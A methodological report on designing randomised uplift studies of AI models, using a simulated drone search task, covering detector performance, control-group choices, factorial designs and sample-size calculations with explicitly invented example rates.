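*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five such detectors, without extra training, on 3,592 drone and satellite images containing 86,558 labelled objects in 80 categories. The best detector, OWLv2, found about a quarter of the objects and raised 2.2 false alarms for each one it found. Its F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct, was 27.6%. Two detectors from the YOLO family scored below 4%.

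The marker task should be easier than that, because it has one category instead of 80. When Tsourveloudis gave Grounding DINO all 80 names at once, it found 218 objects in the entire collection. When he gave it only the names of the categories in each image, its F1 score rose from 0.5% to 7.4%. Adding "aerial view of" to the names made the detections more accurate but left about 98% of the objects undetected. Results also depended heavily on the images, with an F1 score of 53% on one of the source collections and 12% on another.

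With a spread that wide, the organisers can't assume that a paper's figure holds for their field. They should run the detector on a hundred or so pictures from their own simulator, including some with objects that resemble the marker. If it fails, they should check whether the engineer can adapt it. *DroneFINE* (2026) suggests that adaptation is worthwhile. It adapted existing detectors to drone images and reported the best result so far on VisDrone, 2.3% above the previous one. In one of its examples, the original detector mistook dumpsters for cars. Specialists did this work, though, and a participant with six hours could probably do only a much simpler version.

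It also matters whether participants may check detections by eye. OWLv2's false alarms would ruin a run in which the drone acts on every detection by itself, but a person who can look at ten candidate pictures will pick out the marker in seconds. Tsourveloudis likewise thinks a detector with many false alarms may be acceptable when people filter its output. A subtask that public software doesn't do without supervision may therefore become fairly easy with human checking, so the organisers should decide whether to allow it before they sort the subtasks.

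### What student teams manage

The SUAS competition is probably the best public record of people attempting this kind of integration. One of RoboNation's example tasks is to photograph a search area, detect and classify objects in it and report their positions, which is close to the marker task. The competition grew from 10 teams in 2004 (RoboNation, *Competitions*) to 85 registered teams in 2026.

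Free autopilots have long been standard at RoboNation's drone competition. sUAS News' *Autopilots Competitions* (2018) reported that nine of that year's top ten entries flew ArduPilot. Under RoboNation's *4.1 Scoring Tables*, autonomous flight earns at most 50 of the 1,000 mission points, while the group of tasks that includes object detection earns up to 400. Points reflect what the organisers want to reward, so they are only weak evidence of difficulty, but the organisers evidently see little reason to award many points for flying a route.

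UMBC AIAA, a team from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, is a good example of where teams get stuck. In 2025 its aircraft hit every waypoint, but its mapping footage failed, and a member was still writing vision software that the team knew would not fly that year. The team still came 19th in the mission out of 81 registered teams, helped by full marks for how professionally it operated. Many teams get less far. Of the 69 teams sUAS News counted in 2018, 51 came to the event and 47 got airborne. In 2026, 64 of the 85 registered teams qualified to fly, according to RoboNation's *International Students Put Autonomous Aerial Systems to the Test at Skyway Range* (2026). Qualifying in 2025 required a video of the aircraft flying waypoints autonomously. If that rule still applied, about a quarter of the 2026 teams fell short of it or dropped out for other reasons, such as money.

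The teams that manage the integration range from large groups of engineering students to small high-school teams. *Purdue Aerial Robotics places 13th in International UAV Competition* (Cesar, 2023) describes 50 undergraduates from nine majors who worked for nine months. AUVSI (2022), the industry association under whose name the contest then ran, listed two high schools among the top four overall. In 2026, a high-school team of four with no funding and no laboratory was one of only three high schools to earn a place in the flight order (KJRH, *Students from around the world compete in international drone competition in Tulsa*). Younger students manage simpler versions. At a national contest for middle and high schools in July 2026, the beginner teams used autonomous flight to find a defect on a mock construction site (Academy of Model Aeronautics, *Students Put Their Engineering Skills to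 the Test*, 2026).

These teams all had plenty of time. The Washington high-school team met every week and sometimes worked until 11 at night. According to *George Mason students fly into first place with no GPS* (George Mason University, 2026), the students who won a different contest in 2026, with a drone that navigated by camera instead of satellite positioning, had two semesters. Experienced developers are much faster. In the Dronecode Foundation's *2025 Annual Report*, an executive at the drone maker UVify claims that PX4 takes the company from concept to working prototype "in weeks, sometimes days", though this is a testimonial from a company that sells PX4 drones. A few determined teenagers may be able to complete a subtask over a school year that every beginner fails in a six-hour session. If the decision concerns people who have months, a baseline from a one-day trial will be too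 low.

The contest results are biased in both directions. They overstate what an average group could do, because teams choose to enter and those that gave up before registering aren't counted. But they understate what students could do in a simulator, where they wouldn't have to build an aircraft, pass inspections or raise money. Recent results are also doubtful evidence for a baseline without AI, because many students have presumably asked a chatbot for help with their code. The high schools' success in 2022 is more useful evidence because it came before ChatGPT was released.

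Real conditions add failures that a simulator leaves out. At a disaster-relief contest hosted by the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH, 2025), glare and heat caused trouble, and vehicles moving in the distance confused the tracking software. At the 2022 SUAS competition, one team lost control of its aircraft and crashed a minute after switching to automatic flight. If the trial uses a simulator, the test beforehand should use the same simulator, since a subtask may be easy in simulation and hard outdoors.

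### Forums and video tutorials

No published study seems to have measured how often the advice in drone forums and video tutorials is correct, or how long beginners take to find an answer that works. There is better evidence on who writes the advice and how quickly the software changes.

The help available to users of public drone software looks broad. Engineers who write PX4 also answer its users' questions. The Dronecode Foundation commends staff at ARK Electronics, a small hardware company, for the hours they spend on Discord and the forums helping people debug their drones. Student teams add more material every year, because RoboNation's 2025 rules required each team to publish a website and gave the best marks to those with instructional media and a full record of development and testing. Teams also help each other in person. UMBC AIAA got help with its ground station from an Indian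 team at the 2025 event and helped a Turkish team with its emergency settings.

A beginner who posts a question on a forum may wait until the next day for an answer, which is too late for a participant with six hours. In a one-day study, forums are therefore useful mainly for reading answers to other people's questions. The study should let beginners post questions only if they will have time to receive replies.

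Errors are harder to judge. RoboNation's marking scheme for team websites gives marks for thorough documentation and clear layout, but not for whether the instructions work. In 2025 a University of Calgary team placed second of 49 teams for its website and its design report, but 34th for the mission it flew (University of Calgary, *Schulich student squadron flies high at international competition*, 2025). The low mission ranking may be due to a bad day at the airfield, and the website could still be excellent, but a beginner who finds it through a search engine can't easily tell.

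Outdated tutorials are probably the most common problem. In 2025, PX4 1.16 replaced one generation of its simulator with the next, and QGroundControl 5.0 modernised its interface. A video from 2023 may show a simulator that PX4 no longer uses and buttons that have moved. A beginner who follows it exactly may get an error message that the video never mentions. The Dronecode Foundation's testers also found a compatibility problem between a trial version of PX4 1.16 and QGroundControl before release, but people who combine versions on their own have to find such problems themselves.

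Organisers can measure how much time beginners lose to outdated advice while they attempt the subtasks. Each beginner logs every page or video they follow, its date, the software version it covers, the minutes they spent on it and whether the advice worked as written. Organisers can then calculate what share of the advice worked and how much of the session went on advice that didn't. If beginners lose three of their six hours this way, a model that merely identifies which instructions are current could produce a large uplift without any skill at integration. A model trained on the same old tutorials could instead send treated participants to the same missing buttons, and they may trust it for longer than they would trust a video with a date on it.

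## Choosing what the control group may use

Time beginners lose to outdated tutorials affects the uplift only if the control group has to find its own instructions. If the organisers hand out software that they have already installed and tested, they remove much of that lost time, along with any uplift that came from the model pointing people to the right page.

Organisers differ widely in what they let the control group use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some studies gave the control group only basic internet search, while others allowed other software or even human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before AI coding assistants, so a study of these assistants always measures them against some older tool.

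Organisers of a drone study can choose between five controls:

- **Documents-only:** participants get the hardware's manuals and no web access.
- **Web-only:** participants get the open web with AI tools blocked, and must find and install public drone software themselves.
- **Prepared-kit:** participants get the same web access, plus public drone software that the organisers have installed and tested.
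- **Earlier-model:** participants get the prepared kit, plus an older or open-weight AI model.
- **Everyday-tools:** participants use whatever they normally use, including other developers' current AI models.

Each control on the list includes everything in the one before it, up to and including the earlier-model control. The everyday-tools control breaks this pattern, because participants may have a subscription to an excellent AI model but no drone software on their own laptops.

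### The matching rule

The treated group must have everything the control group has, plus the model under test. Otherwise the measured difference includes the effects of any other differences between the groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also calls for conditions that are identical except for AI access. Organisers can easily break this rule without noticing.

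Many AI models can search the web. If the treated group's model can search but the control group has only manuals, the measured uplift includes the value of a search engine. The organisers should either switch off the model's search or give both groups web access.

It is a mistake to limit treated participants to the model under test while the control group keeps its everyday tools, including AI assistants. Treated participants would lose the assistant they know best, and the study could then find negative uplift for a model that would have helped people who added it to their usual tools.

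If the control group uses an older model in a chat window while the treated group uses the new model in a program that can edit files and run commands, some of the difference in their results will come from the program. For control groups with no AI model, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features disabled.

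Training is harder to match. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, both groups had the internet, and the organisers blocked all known AI tools for the control group. But the treated group received training in how to use AI models, so the trial measured the combined effect of the models and the training. The training may be sensible, because one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expects little uplift for someone who has never used generative AI. A drone study that trains its treated group for an hour could spend an hour teaching the control group to search documentation and check which software version a page covers.

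Treated participants might have the kit but use a model that can't read its files, so they would have to copy error messages into a chat window by hand. This doesn't break the rule, but the organisers should report it, because the model might be much more useful if it could inspect the software directly.

### Controls without a general-purpose AI model

A documents-only control measures what the model adds for someone who has the hardware but no other resources. It is cheap to run, since the organisers need only the manuals and a room without internet, but few drone owners are in that position. The matching rule also keeps the model group off the web, so neither group can download an autopilot or a detector. A model can write code, but it can't supply a detector trained on thousands of labelled photographs. Unless the aircraft arrives with its software installed, both groups may fail nearly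 every task, and the measured uplift will then be close to zero.

Organisers who notice this may give the treated group web access so that it can act on the model's advice. Only that group can then get ArduPilot and YOLO, which inflates the measured uplift, as described earlier. A documents-only control is therefore likely to understate uplift if the organisers follow the matching rule and overstate it if they don't. It can still answer a narrow question, such as whether a model helps people understand a flight controller's manual.

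A web-only control measures what the model adds for someone who already has a search engine. A short session can exaggerate the uplift, because a participant who spends four of six hours on installation has little time left for the task, whereas someone at home could continue the next day. Contamination reduces the measured uplift. McCaslin and colleagues warn that control participants may meet AI through search engines and AI-written web pages, or use a chatbot after hours. One interviewee contrasted chatbots, which anyone with a phone can use, with trial drugs, which patients in the control group probably can't get.

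Organisers have to pay for blocking and supervision, and they may struggle to recruit people willing to work without AI. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had this trouble when it repeated a study of experienced open-source programmers (METR 2026). The programmers proposed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its estimate of the speedup was probably too low because it was missing the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

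If a drone study gives everyone the same task, participants can't hold tasks back. But any study whose control group has no AI model can still lose the people who rely on AI most. Higher pay may help. At METR's two rates, $50 and $150 an hour, paying 50 control participants for one six-hour session costs $15,000 or $45,000.

A prepared-kit control measures what the model adds once the public software is working. In the sheep survey, participants would start with an autopilot, a ground station and a detector already running, and would spend their time on integration. Fewer would get stuck on problems with a particular laptop, so the results should be less noisy. The organisers need an engineer to build and test the kit, identical computers to run it on and a saved copy of every version. Most of the cost is one-off, so the cost per person falls as the study grows. This control could make uplift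 look too small or too large, and the direction is harder to predict than for the other controls.

### Controls that include an AI model

Giving the control group an earlier model shows what the new model adds to one that people already have. An open-weight model is usually the better choice, because a developer can't change or withdraw a copy that the organisers have saved. A hosted model can change during a study. One interviewee found that a hosted model had begun to refuse more requests, and the researchers could no longer use the previous version. With an open-weight model, the organisers have to pay for computers powerful enough to run it for everyone at once, as well as for the kit.

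The choice of older model affects the result as much as the choice of software. If it is only slightly older than the new one, the measured uplift will leave out the accumulated progress, as with the six invented models. If it is two years old, or participants get little out of it because they are used to something better, the measured uplift will be larger than the advantage people would actually gain. The organisers can limit their freedom to choose by fixing a rule in advance, such as using the open-weight model with the best score on a named benchmark on the day the design becomes final.

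An everyday-tools control measures what people would gain by adding the new model to what they use now. Recruiting is easier because nobody has to give up a tool, and METR's experience is a good argument for this option. The organisers need to prepare very little, but they have to record which tools and subscriptions each person used. One control participant may pay for the best rival coding assistant while another uses a free chatbot or nothing, which makes the results noisier. The uplift over current rivals is also usually small, so the study needs many people and may be expensive in total, even though the cost per participant is low.

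The result also depends on who takes part. If a study is meant to learn about farmers but recruits engineering students, it could make the new model look less useful than it would be to farmers, because the students probably use better AI models than farmers do.

### Should the organisers supply the software?

The hardest choice is between the web-only and prepared-kit controls. One reason to supply a kit is that a determined person will find ArduPilot, which is free and well documented. If half the control group never gets it running, the study has partly measured patience with installation. A kit also makes up for some of the difference between a volunteer with six hours and someone with months.

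The argument against supplying a kit is that finding, choosing and joining tools is the work the model helps with, so the kit removes the effect the study is trying to measure. Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, in which AI models had to write software that flies a drone around an office, supports this view. Known algorithms exist for each part of the job, but according to Anthropic, the hard part is finding existing resources that could solve the problem, adapting them and making them work together. People without a model can also choose badly. In Project Fetch, the web-only team believed wrong claims online and abandoned the easiest way to connect to its robot until Anthropic gave it a hint.

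A biology study offers some evidence of what happens when the organisers supply the key resource. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners who had AI models with beginners who had only the internet, on eight sets of computer-based tasks. The beginners with models did better on seven. The exception was a long design task for which both groups received the published paper describing the underlying method. The control group scored 0.582 and the group with models 0.534, which is no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, because the paper was supplied, participants only had to read it instead of searching the literature. On another of the study's coding tasks, the control group scored 0.167 and the group with models 0.778, so the models could evidently help with programming.

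That is weak evidence for the argument against supplying a kit. Nobody attempted the design task without the paper, so the study can't show what the paper changed. The researchers didn't give the models the paper, the models sometimes refused to help, and the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section. Any of these could have lowered the treated group's score.

Each side is right about part of the work. A beginner can learn that ArduPilot exists without an AI model, because almost any search for a free autopilot will turn it up. Getting an autopilot, a simulator and a detector in versions that work together is much harder, even for specialists, and a determined person's ability to find ArduPilot is little evidence that they can do it. Giving the control group a prepared kit removes this step, along with any help the model would have given with it.

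A prepared kit can contain a working autopilot and a working detector but nothing that passes pictures from one to the other, which leaves participants to connect them. If the kit includes a framework that already joins them, most of that work is gone. Two studies that both use a "prepared kit" could therefore leave participants with very different amounts of integration to do, so researchers should report which connections between programs worked when the session began.

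The pre-trial test with beginners can show how much the dispute matters for a particular task. If most of them reach the equivalent of the kit within the first hour, supplying it makes little difference. If they need four of the six hours, the decision to supply it may affect the measured uplift more than the model's ability does.

A prepared software kit gives the control group expert help. The engineer who built it has compared detectors, rejected the ones that miss objects seen from above, matched the versions and fixed the faults, so participants get the benefit of several days of skilled work. Even a list of recommended programs provides some of this help, because participants no longer have to choose the programs themselves. In some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues heard about, control groups were openly given access to human experts. A prepared kit does something similar,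 but readers may think of it as only free software.

The developer of the model being tested might prefer a small uplift, and a well-chosen kit for the control group can produce one. The organisers can limit this by selecting software according to a rule, such as using each project's default stable version on a stated date. They can also ask someone with no stake in the result to build the kit before anyone has seen results from the model. Publishing how many hours the engineer spent on the kit would help readers judge how much expertise the control group received.

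Organisers can also make the control group's task harder. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends obstacles that might be hard to diagnose without AI, such as limited time, incomplete reagents or mislabelled samples. A drone study could use two programs whose versions don't match. That would be a reasonable test of fault-finding, but the organisers would be setting the baseline themselves. The report should describe every planted fault, because a reader who thinks the control group simply had "public drone software" would misunderstand the result.

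### Why a kit can shrink uplift or raise it

A study that runs only the prepared-kit comparison can present its uplift as a minimum when the kit substitutes for the model. People without a kit would then need the model more, so their uplift should be at least as large. For example, if the model mostly helps people choose compatible versions, it adds little for people whose kit already contains them.

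Giving both groups a software kit can raise the uplift if the model is useful only after the software works. Suppose a problem with the graphics driver stops most participants from starting the simulator, and the model, which receives only what they type, can't solve it. Without a kit, both groups spend the session on the same error message, and the uplift is near zero. With a kit, everyone has a working simulator. Many of the treated participants then finish by asking the model to write the program that passes pictures to the detector, while most of the control group can't write it.

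A kit can also make the model's advice worse. A model trained on outdated tutorials may give instructions that don't match the kit's software. Without the kit, it might have led people to install the older version those tutorials cover, and its instructions would have worked. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, volunteers with AI became confused when it gave them false details about the laboratory equipment. The matching rule requires that treated participants also have the kit's own manual, so they can at least check the model's instructions against it.

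The uplift over a prepared kit can be larger or smaller than the uplift over web-only access, so organisers can't assume in advance that it is a lower bound. To call it one, they need to measure both.

### The four-group design

The organisers can measure both by randomly assigning participants to four groups, all with the same web access. One group gets neither the kit nor the model, one gets only the kit, one gets only the model, and one gets both. Each group with the model then has a control group that differs from it only in lacking the model, so the design satisfies the matching rule.

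Here are two invented sets of success rates:

| What the kit does | Neither | Kit only | Model only | Kit and model | Uplift without the kit | Uplift with the kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes for the model | 10% | 40% | 45% | 55% | 35 points | 15 points |
| Lets the model do more | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10 points | 30 points |

The difference between the two uplifts is called the interaction. It is −20 points in the top row, where the kit does much of what the model would have done, and +20 points in the bottom row. A study with only the web-only comparison would find the model more useful in the top row than in the bottom row, and one with only the prepared-kit comparison would find the opposite.

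The design also shows what the kit achieves without the model. In the top row, 40% of people complete the task with the kit alone and 45% with the model alone. If someone published that kit, beginners would have most of what the model offers, and restricting the model would achieve less than its 35-point uplift suggests. In the bottom row, neither helps much by itself, so a government would need to consider the combination.

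Leaving out one group to save money doesn't work well. If the organisers run only a web-only group, a prepared-kit group and a group with both the kit and the model, they can measure the model's uplift over the kit but not its uplift without the kit, because comparing the kit-and-model group with the web-only group breaks the matching rule. In the bottom row, that comparison gives 40 points, although the model adds at most 30.

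The main drawback is the number of people needed to measure the interaction. Suppose each group has *n* people and the variance of one person's result is σ² in every group. The variance of the model's average uplift, across people with and without the kit, is σ²/*n*. The variance of the interaction is 4σ²/*n*, because it adds the variances of four success rates without averaging. A study therefore needs about four times as many people to measure an interaction as precisely as an average effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same factor. If the interaction is only half as large as the average effect, detecting it takes about sixteen times as many people as detecting the average effect.

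With 50 people in each group, the −20 points in the top row would have a 95% confidence interval from about −45 to +5, so the organisers couldn't be confident that the kit reduced the uplift at all. They would need about 270 people in each group, or more than 1,000 in total, to have a 95% chance of detecting the interaction at the 5% significance level. The median study in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants.

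A small four-group study can still be worthwhile, because it gives separate estimates of uplift with and without the kit. With 50 people in each group, the 35-point uplift in the top row would have an interval of about 19 to 51 points, clearly above zero. The organisers should report the interaction with its interval but not treat it as established.

### Running the model without people

Vaccaro and colleagues ask for an AI-alone condition alongside two others, people without AI and people with it. In a drone study, the model would get the same task description, simulator, software and time limit as the participants. It would also need a program that lets it run commands and see the results. No one has to be recruited or paid, so this condition costs little to add.

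A model-alone condition shows whether people and the model achieve more together than either does separately. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a synergy ratio, which divides the result of people with AI by the better result of people alone or AI alone. In the first section's example, 40% of the control group and 60% of the treated group finished the sheep survey, so the uplift ratio was 1.5. If the model alone finished it in 70% of runs, the synergy ratio would be 60 ÷ 70, or about 0.86, meaning that people with the model would have done worse than the model alone.

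Something like this happened to the beginners whom Zhang and colleagues studied. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 0.492 and beginners using models scored 0.253. Zhang and colleagues think that poor judgement about when to rely on the models may explain part of such gaps. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields, beginners with models did better, scoring 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model alone. Only ten people took these written tests, so both comparisons are weak evidence about people in general.

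If the model does better alone than people do with it, the measured uplift probably understates what people could get from it with more practice or by handing over the whole task. A developer deciding on safeguards should take that seriously, because users will learn. If the model fails alone but people succeed with it, the result depends on their skill, and organisers should be careful about applying it to a different group of people.

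The same run is useful before the trial. Ilie, Freeman and Troy describe how Anthropic checked, before Project Fetch, whether its model could do the tasks without help. It couldn't, and it got stuck connecting to the robot, as the team without the model later did. If a model finishes a task alone in nearly every run, a human trial will mostly measure whether participants let the model work, and the organisers may want a harder task.

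The organisers should run the model many times and report the share of runs that succeed. In Project Pilot, about six months passed between a model managing something once and newer models doing it consistently. Running the model with and without the kit would also give an early indication of whether the kit substitutes for the model or lets it do more, though a person can sometimes fix an installation that the model can't, and vice versa.

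Neither a reference solution nor an AI-alone run can replace the control group. Project Pilot scored models against software that people wrote with the help of AI coding assistants. Anthropic describes that baseline as neither the floor of what people can do unassisted nor the ceiling of what people and AI can achieve together. A model that reaches it has matched an AI-assisted team, but this doesn't show how much the model would improve anyone's work.

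### Which control to choose

Organisers who can afford only one control should choose it according to the decision the study will inform and the people that decision concerns. If they can afford two, the matching rule determines how many groups they need. Two controls that differ only in their AI models can share one treated group. For example, the first group could have the kit alone, the second the kit and an older model, and the third the kit and both the older and new models. The new model's uplift is the difference between the second and third groups, and the combined effect of both models is the difference between the first and third. Two controls that differ in drone software each need their own treated group, for a total of four groups.

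| Purpose | One control | Second control | Groups with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to release a model | Everyday-tools | Web-only | 3 |
| Test a threshold that refers to tools from before chatbots | Web-only | Prepared-kit | 4 |
| Judge what AI has changed for beginners with a few days | Web-only | Prepared-kit | 4 |
| Judge what AI has changed for experienced people, or beginners with months | Prepared-kit | Web-only | 4 |
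| Decide whether to restrict access to newer models | Earlier-model | Prepared-kit | 3 |

When a study informs a release decision and one control group uses its everyday tools, a web-only group is a better second control group than one given a prepared kit. Participants in both groups then find their own drone software, so the difference between their results estimates what existing AI models already contribute. The organisers should let the web-only participants keep any drone software they normally use, or the estimate will also include the effect of that software.

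Testing against a threshold may require both a web-only control and one with the tools already installed, because thresholds rarely specify who installs them. OpenAI's biological threshold refers to "unlimited access" to the tools of 2021. In a similar threshold for drones, "access" could reasonably mean having a search engine or having a working kit. Organisers who can run only one control should ask whoever wrote the threshold which meaning was intended. If they get no answer and the threshold concerns beginners, they should use the web-only control.

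To judge what AI has changed, a study should give the treated group all the AI models that people use. The control group's prepared kit then substitutes for time. Someone with months can install the software and recover from a bad tutorial, so the kit is a better approximation of what that person could do without AI than six hours with a search engine. For a beginner with a weekend, web access alone is closer.

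An earlier-model control is suitable for evaluating a restriction only if the older model would remain available under it. The difference between the older-model group and the prepared-kit control, which has no AI model, then measures how much AI help would remain.

The table leaves out the documents-only control because people affected by these decisions can nearly always use the web. Organisers who run two controls may be tempted to emphasise whichever gives the more convenient uplift, so they should state before the trial which comparison they will base the decision on.

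## How the choice of control changes the result: a worked example

Organisers who test one model on one task with the same kind of participants can report that it multiplies success by twelve or that it barely matters, depending only on the control group they choose. The marker task illustrates this. The success rates for the task in this section are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow and are not forecasts of what a real study would find.

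The participants are adults who can program but have never flown a drone. They have six hours to make a simulated drone find a coloured marker in a field and hover above it, and everyone gets the same simulated aircraft and field. Of the participants with open web access and the model under test, 60% succeed. The percentages in the next two tables are true success rates, so none of the differences between them comes from chance.

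### One treated group against four controls

| Control group | Control group's success rate | Treated group's success rate (web and model) | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents-only | 5% | 60% | 55 points | 12 | 8 |
| Web-only | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3 | 20 |
| Prepared-kit | 45% | 60% | 15 points | 1.33 | 171 |
| Earlier-model | 57% | 60% | 3 points | 1.05 | 4,231 |

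Vaccaro and colleagues give a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should plan to detect. Only the documents-only control gives a higher ratio. A developer who had promised stronger safeguards at a ratio of 5 would have to introduce them after a study with that control, but not after a study with any of the others.

The 55 points in the top row combine the effects of the model and the web, because the treated group has both and the control group has neither. People with the web and no model succeed 20% of the time, 15 points more than people with only the manuals. So 15 of the 55 points come from web access, and the model adds the other 40 for people who can already search.

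The ratio is also unstable when the baseline is low. If 8% of the documents-only group succeeded instead of 5%, the ratio would fall from 12 to 7.5, while the difference would fall only from 55 points to 52. A three-point change in the baseline is well within the error of most studies, so the ratio can be far off even in a well-run study.

In the bottom two rows, the control group has a working kit that the treated group lacks, and in the last row the control group also has an older AI model. These comparisons measure whether the new model makes up for the missing kit. Few people outside a study would have to choose between the kit and the model, since a person who has the kit can use the model too.

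### Giving both groups the same tools

Under the matching rule, the treated group gets everything the control group has, plus the model. Suppose that 75% of people succeed with the kit and the model, and that adding the older model doesn't help people who have the new one. Suppose also that only 10% of people succeed with the manuals and the model, because without the web they can't download an autopilot or a detector.

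| What both groups have | Without the model | With the model | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals only | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 2 | 432 |
| Web | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 3 | 20 |
| Web and kit | 45% | 75% | 30 points | 1.67 | 38 |
| Web, kit and older model | 57% | 75% | 18 points | 1.32 | 105 |

The uplift over the prepared kit doubles from 15 points to 30, and the uplift over the older model rises from 3 points to 18. A developer who relied on the unmatched comparison would have concluded that the new model was hardly better than the old one. The uplift over the documents-only control falls from 55 points to 5.

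Together, the two tables split the 55 points into 15 from the web alone, 5 from the model alone, and 35 that appear only when people have both. The model therefore has no single share of the 55 points, because it adds 40 for people who have the web and 5 for people who don't.

The kit raises success by 25 points for people without the model (20% to 45%) but by 15 points for people with it (60% to 75%), so the kit provides some of the same help as the model. In the four-group design, this difference is an interaction of −10 points.

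The difference and the ratio rank these rows differently. The model helps people with only manuals the least by the difference, but by the ratio it helps them more than it helps people with the kit, because 10% is twice 5%. The difference shows how many extra successes to expect. If 1,000 people attempt the task, there are 50 more successes with only manuals and 300 more with the kit. The ratio is more convenient for comparing tasks with different scoring, but it doesn't show how many people are affected. Reporting both success rates lets readers calculate either measure.

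### How many people each comparison needs

The numbers of people in the tables come from a standard formula for comparing two proportions. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give it in this form:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, z₂ is 0.84. (z₁ + z₂)² is therefore about 7.85. For the unmatched comparison with the prepared kit, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.24) ÷ 0.15², which is just over 170, so the organisers need 171 people per group.

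Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed, which is why the unmatched comparisons with strong controls need so many. Matching the groups reduces the number from 171 to 38 for the prepared kit and from 4,231 to 105 for the older model. With 50 people per group, the study has about a 33% chance of detecting the 15-point difference without matching and about a 90% chance of detecting the 30-point difference with matching.

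Even with matched groups, a stronger control usually leaves a smaller effect to find. Naqvi and colleagues describe this pattern in the training of health professionals, where studies that compare a teaching method with no teaching typically find effects of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. Comparisons between two active methods often find only 0.1 to 0.3, and these studies have the most severe shortages of participants. Testing an AI model against an older one also compares two active kinds of help, so organisers should expect to need many more participants than past studies with weaker controls did.

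Planning around a relative improvement without stating the baseline is also a mistake, as Naqvi and colleagues warn. A study of a model that raises success by a third needs 171 people per group if the rate goes from 45% to 60%, but 903 if it goes from 15% to 20%.

Organisers don't know the true success rates before the trial, and a small pilot estimates them poorly. Suppose they estimate from a pilot with twenty beginners that 35% of the prepared-kit group will succeed, when the true rate is 45%. They would plan for a 40-point difference and recruit 21 people per group, which gives them only about a 55% chance of detecting the real 30-point difference. Naqvi and colleagues recommend using pilots to learn about recruitment, dropout and variability, and planning the trial around the smallest difference that would matter to the decision.

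Stricter standards raise all of these numbers. The matched prepared-kit comparison needs 63 people per group instead of 38 with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. It needs 65 with 80% power and the 0.005 significance threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for novel claims.

The formula is least reliable when it gives small group sizes. It assumes that observed success rates follow a bell curve around the true rates, but most control groups of eight people, each with a 5% chance of success, would have no successes. With eight people per group, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would detect the 55-point difference only about 49% of the time, and the organisers would need 13 per group to detect it 80% of the time. *Statistical primer*, a guide to these calculations, uses a slightly different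 formula that gives 11 for this comparison, but the two formulas nearly agree for larger studies (173 against 171 for the unmatched prepared-kit comparison). Organisers who expect to need fewer than about 30 people per group should calculate the power exactly or by simulation.

### When almost everyone in the control group fails

If the control group's true success rate is 5%, the chance that all ten participants fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they all fail, the organisers would report an infinite uplift ratio. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a novel capability, but in this example one person in twenty can do the task with only manuals.

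Even when some control participants succeed, the ratio is unstable. Suppose six of ten treated participants succeed. The ratio is 6 if one of the ten control participants succeeds, which happens about 32% of the time, and 3 if two do. It can't equal the true ratio of 12, because that would require 5% of the ten control participants to succeed. The difference is more stable, at 60, 50 or 40 percentage points for zero, one or two control successes, against a true value of 55.

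Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%, so a cautious report would give the ratio as at least 2.3, and even that figure ignores the uncertainty in the treated group's rate. The organisers would need 59 control participants to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one control success. Past studies have often been much smaller. Two of those listed by Vaccaro and colleagues had eight and ten people per condition, though both used graded scores, which are less prone to this problem than a count of people who finish.

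A floor effect can also hide uplift if the task is so hard that nearly everyone in both groups fails. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* planned for success rates of 18.8% in the control group and 40.4% in the treated group, but observed 6.6% and 5.2%. So few participants finished that the trial gave little information about the effect on completion. Organisers of the marker task can reduce this risk by also scoring partial progress, such as whether the drone flies the search route and whether camera images reach the detector.

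### When almost everyone succeeds

Now suppose the organisers double the time limit to twelve hours, and with the prepared kit 70% of people succeed without the model and 85% with it. The uplift is 15 points, half of what it was with six hours, so the organisers need 118 people per group to detect it instead of 38.

Most of that drop is a ceiling effect. With six hours, 55% of the control group failed, and the model cut the failure rate by 30 points, a reduction of about 55%. With twelve hours, 30% failed, and the model cut the rate by 15 points, a reduction of half. The proportional reduction is similar, but with twelve hours there are fewer failures to prevent.

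For someone who has twelve hours, the model does add 15 points, and the six-hour figure would overstate its effect. But a reader who compared a six-hour study of an old model with a twelve-hour study of a new one could wrongly conclude that models had become less useful. This 15 points is also easy to confuse with the 15 points in the unmatched prepared-kit comparison, which was low because the treated group had no kit.

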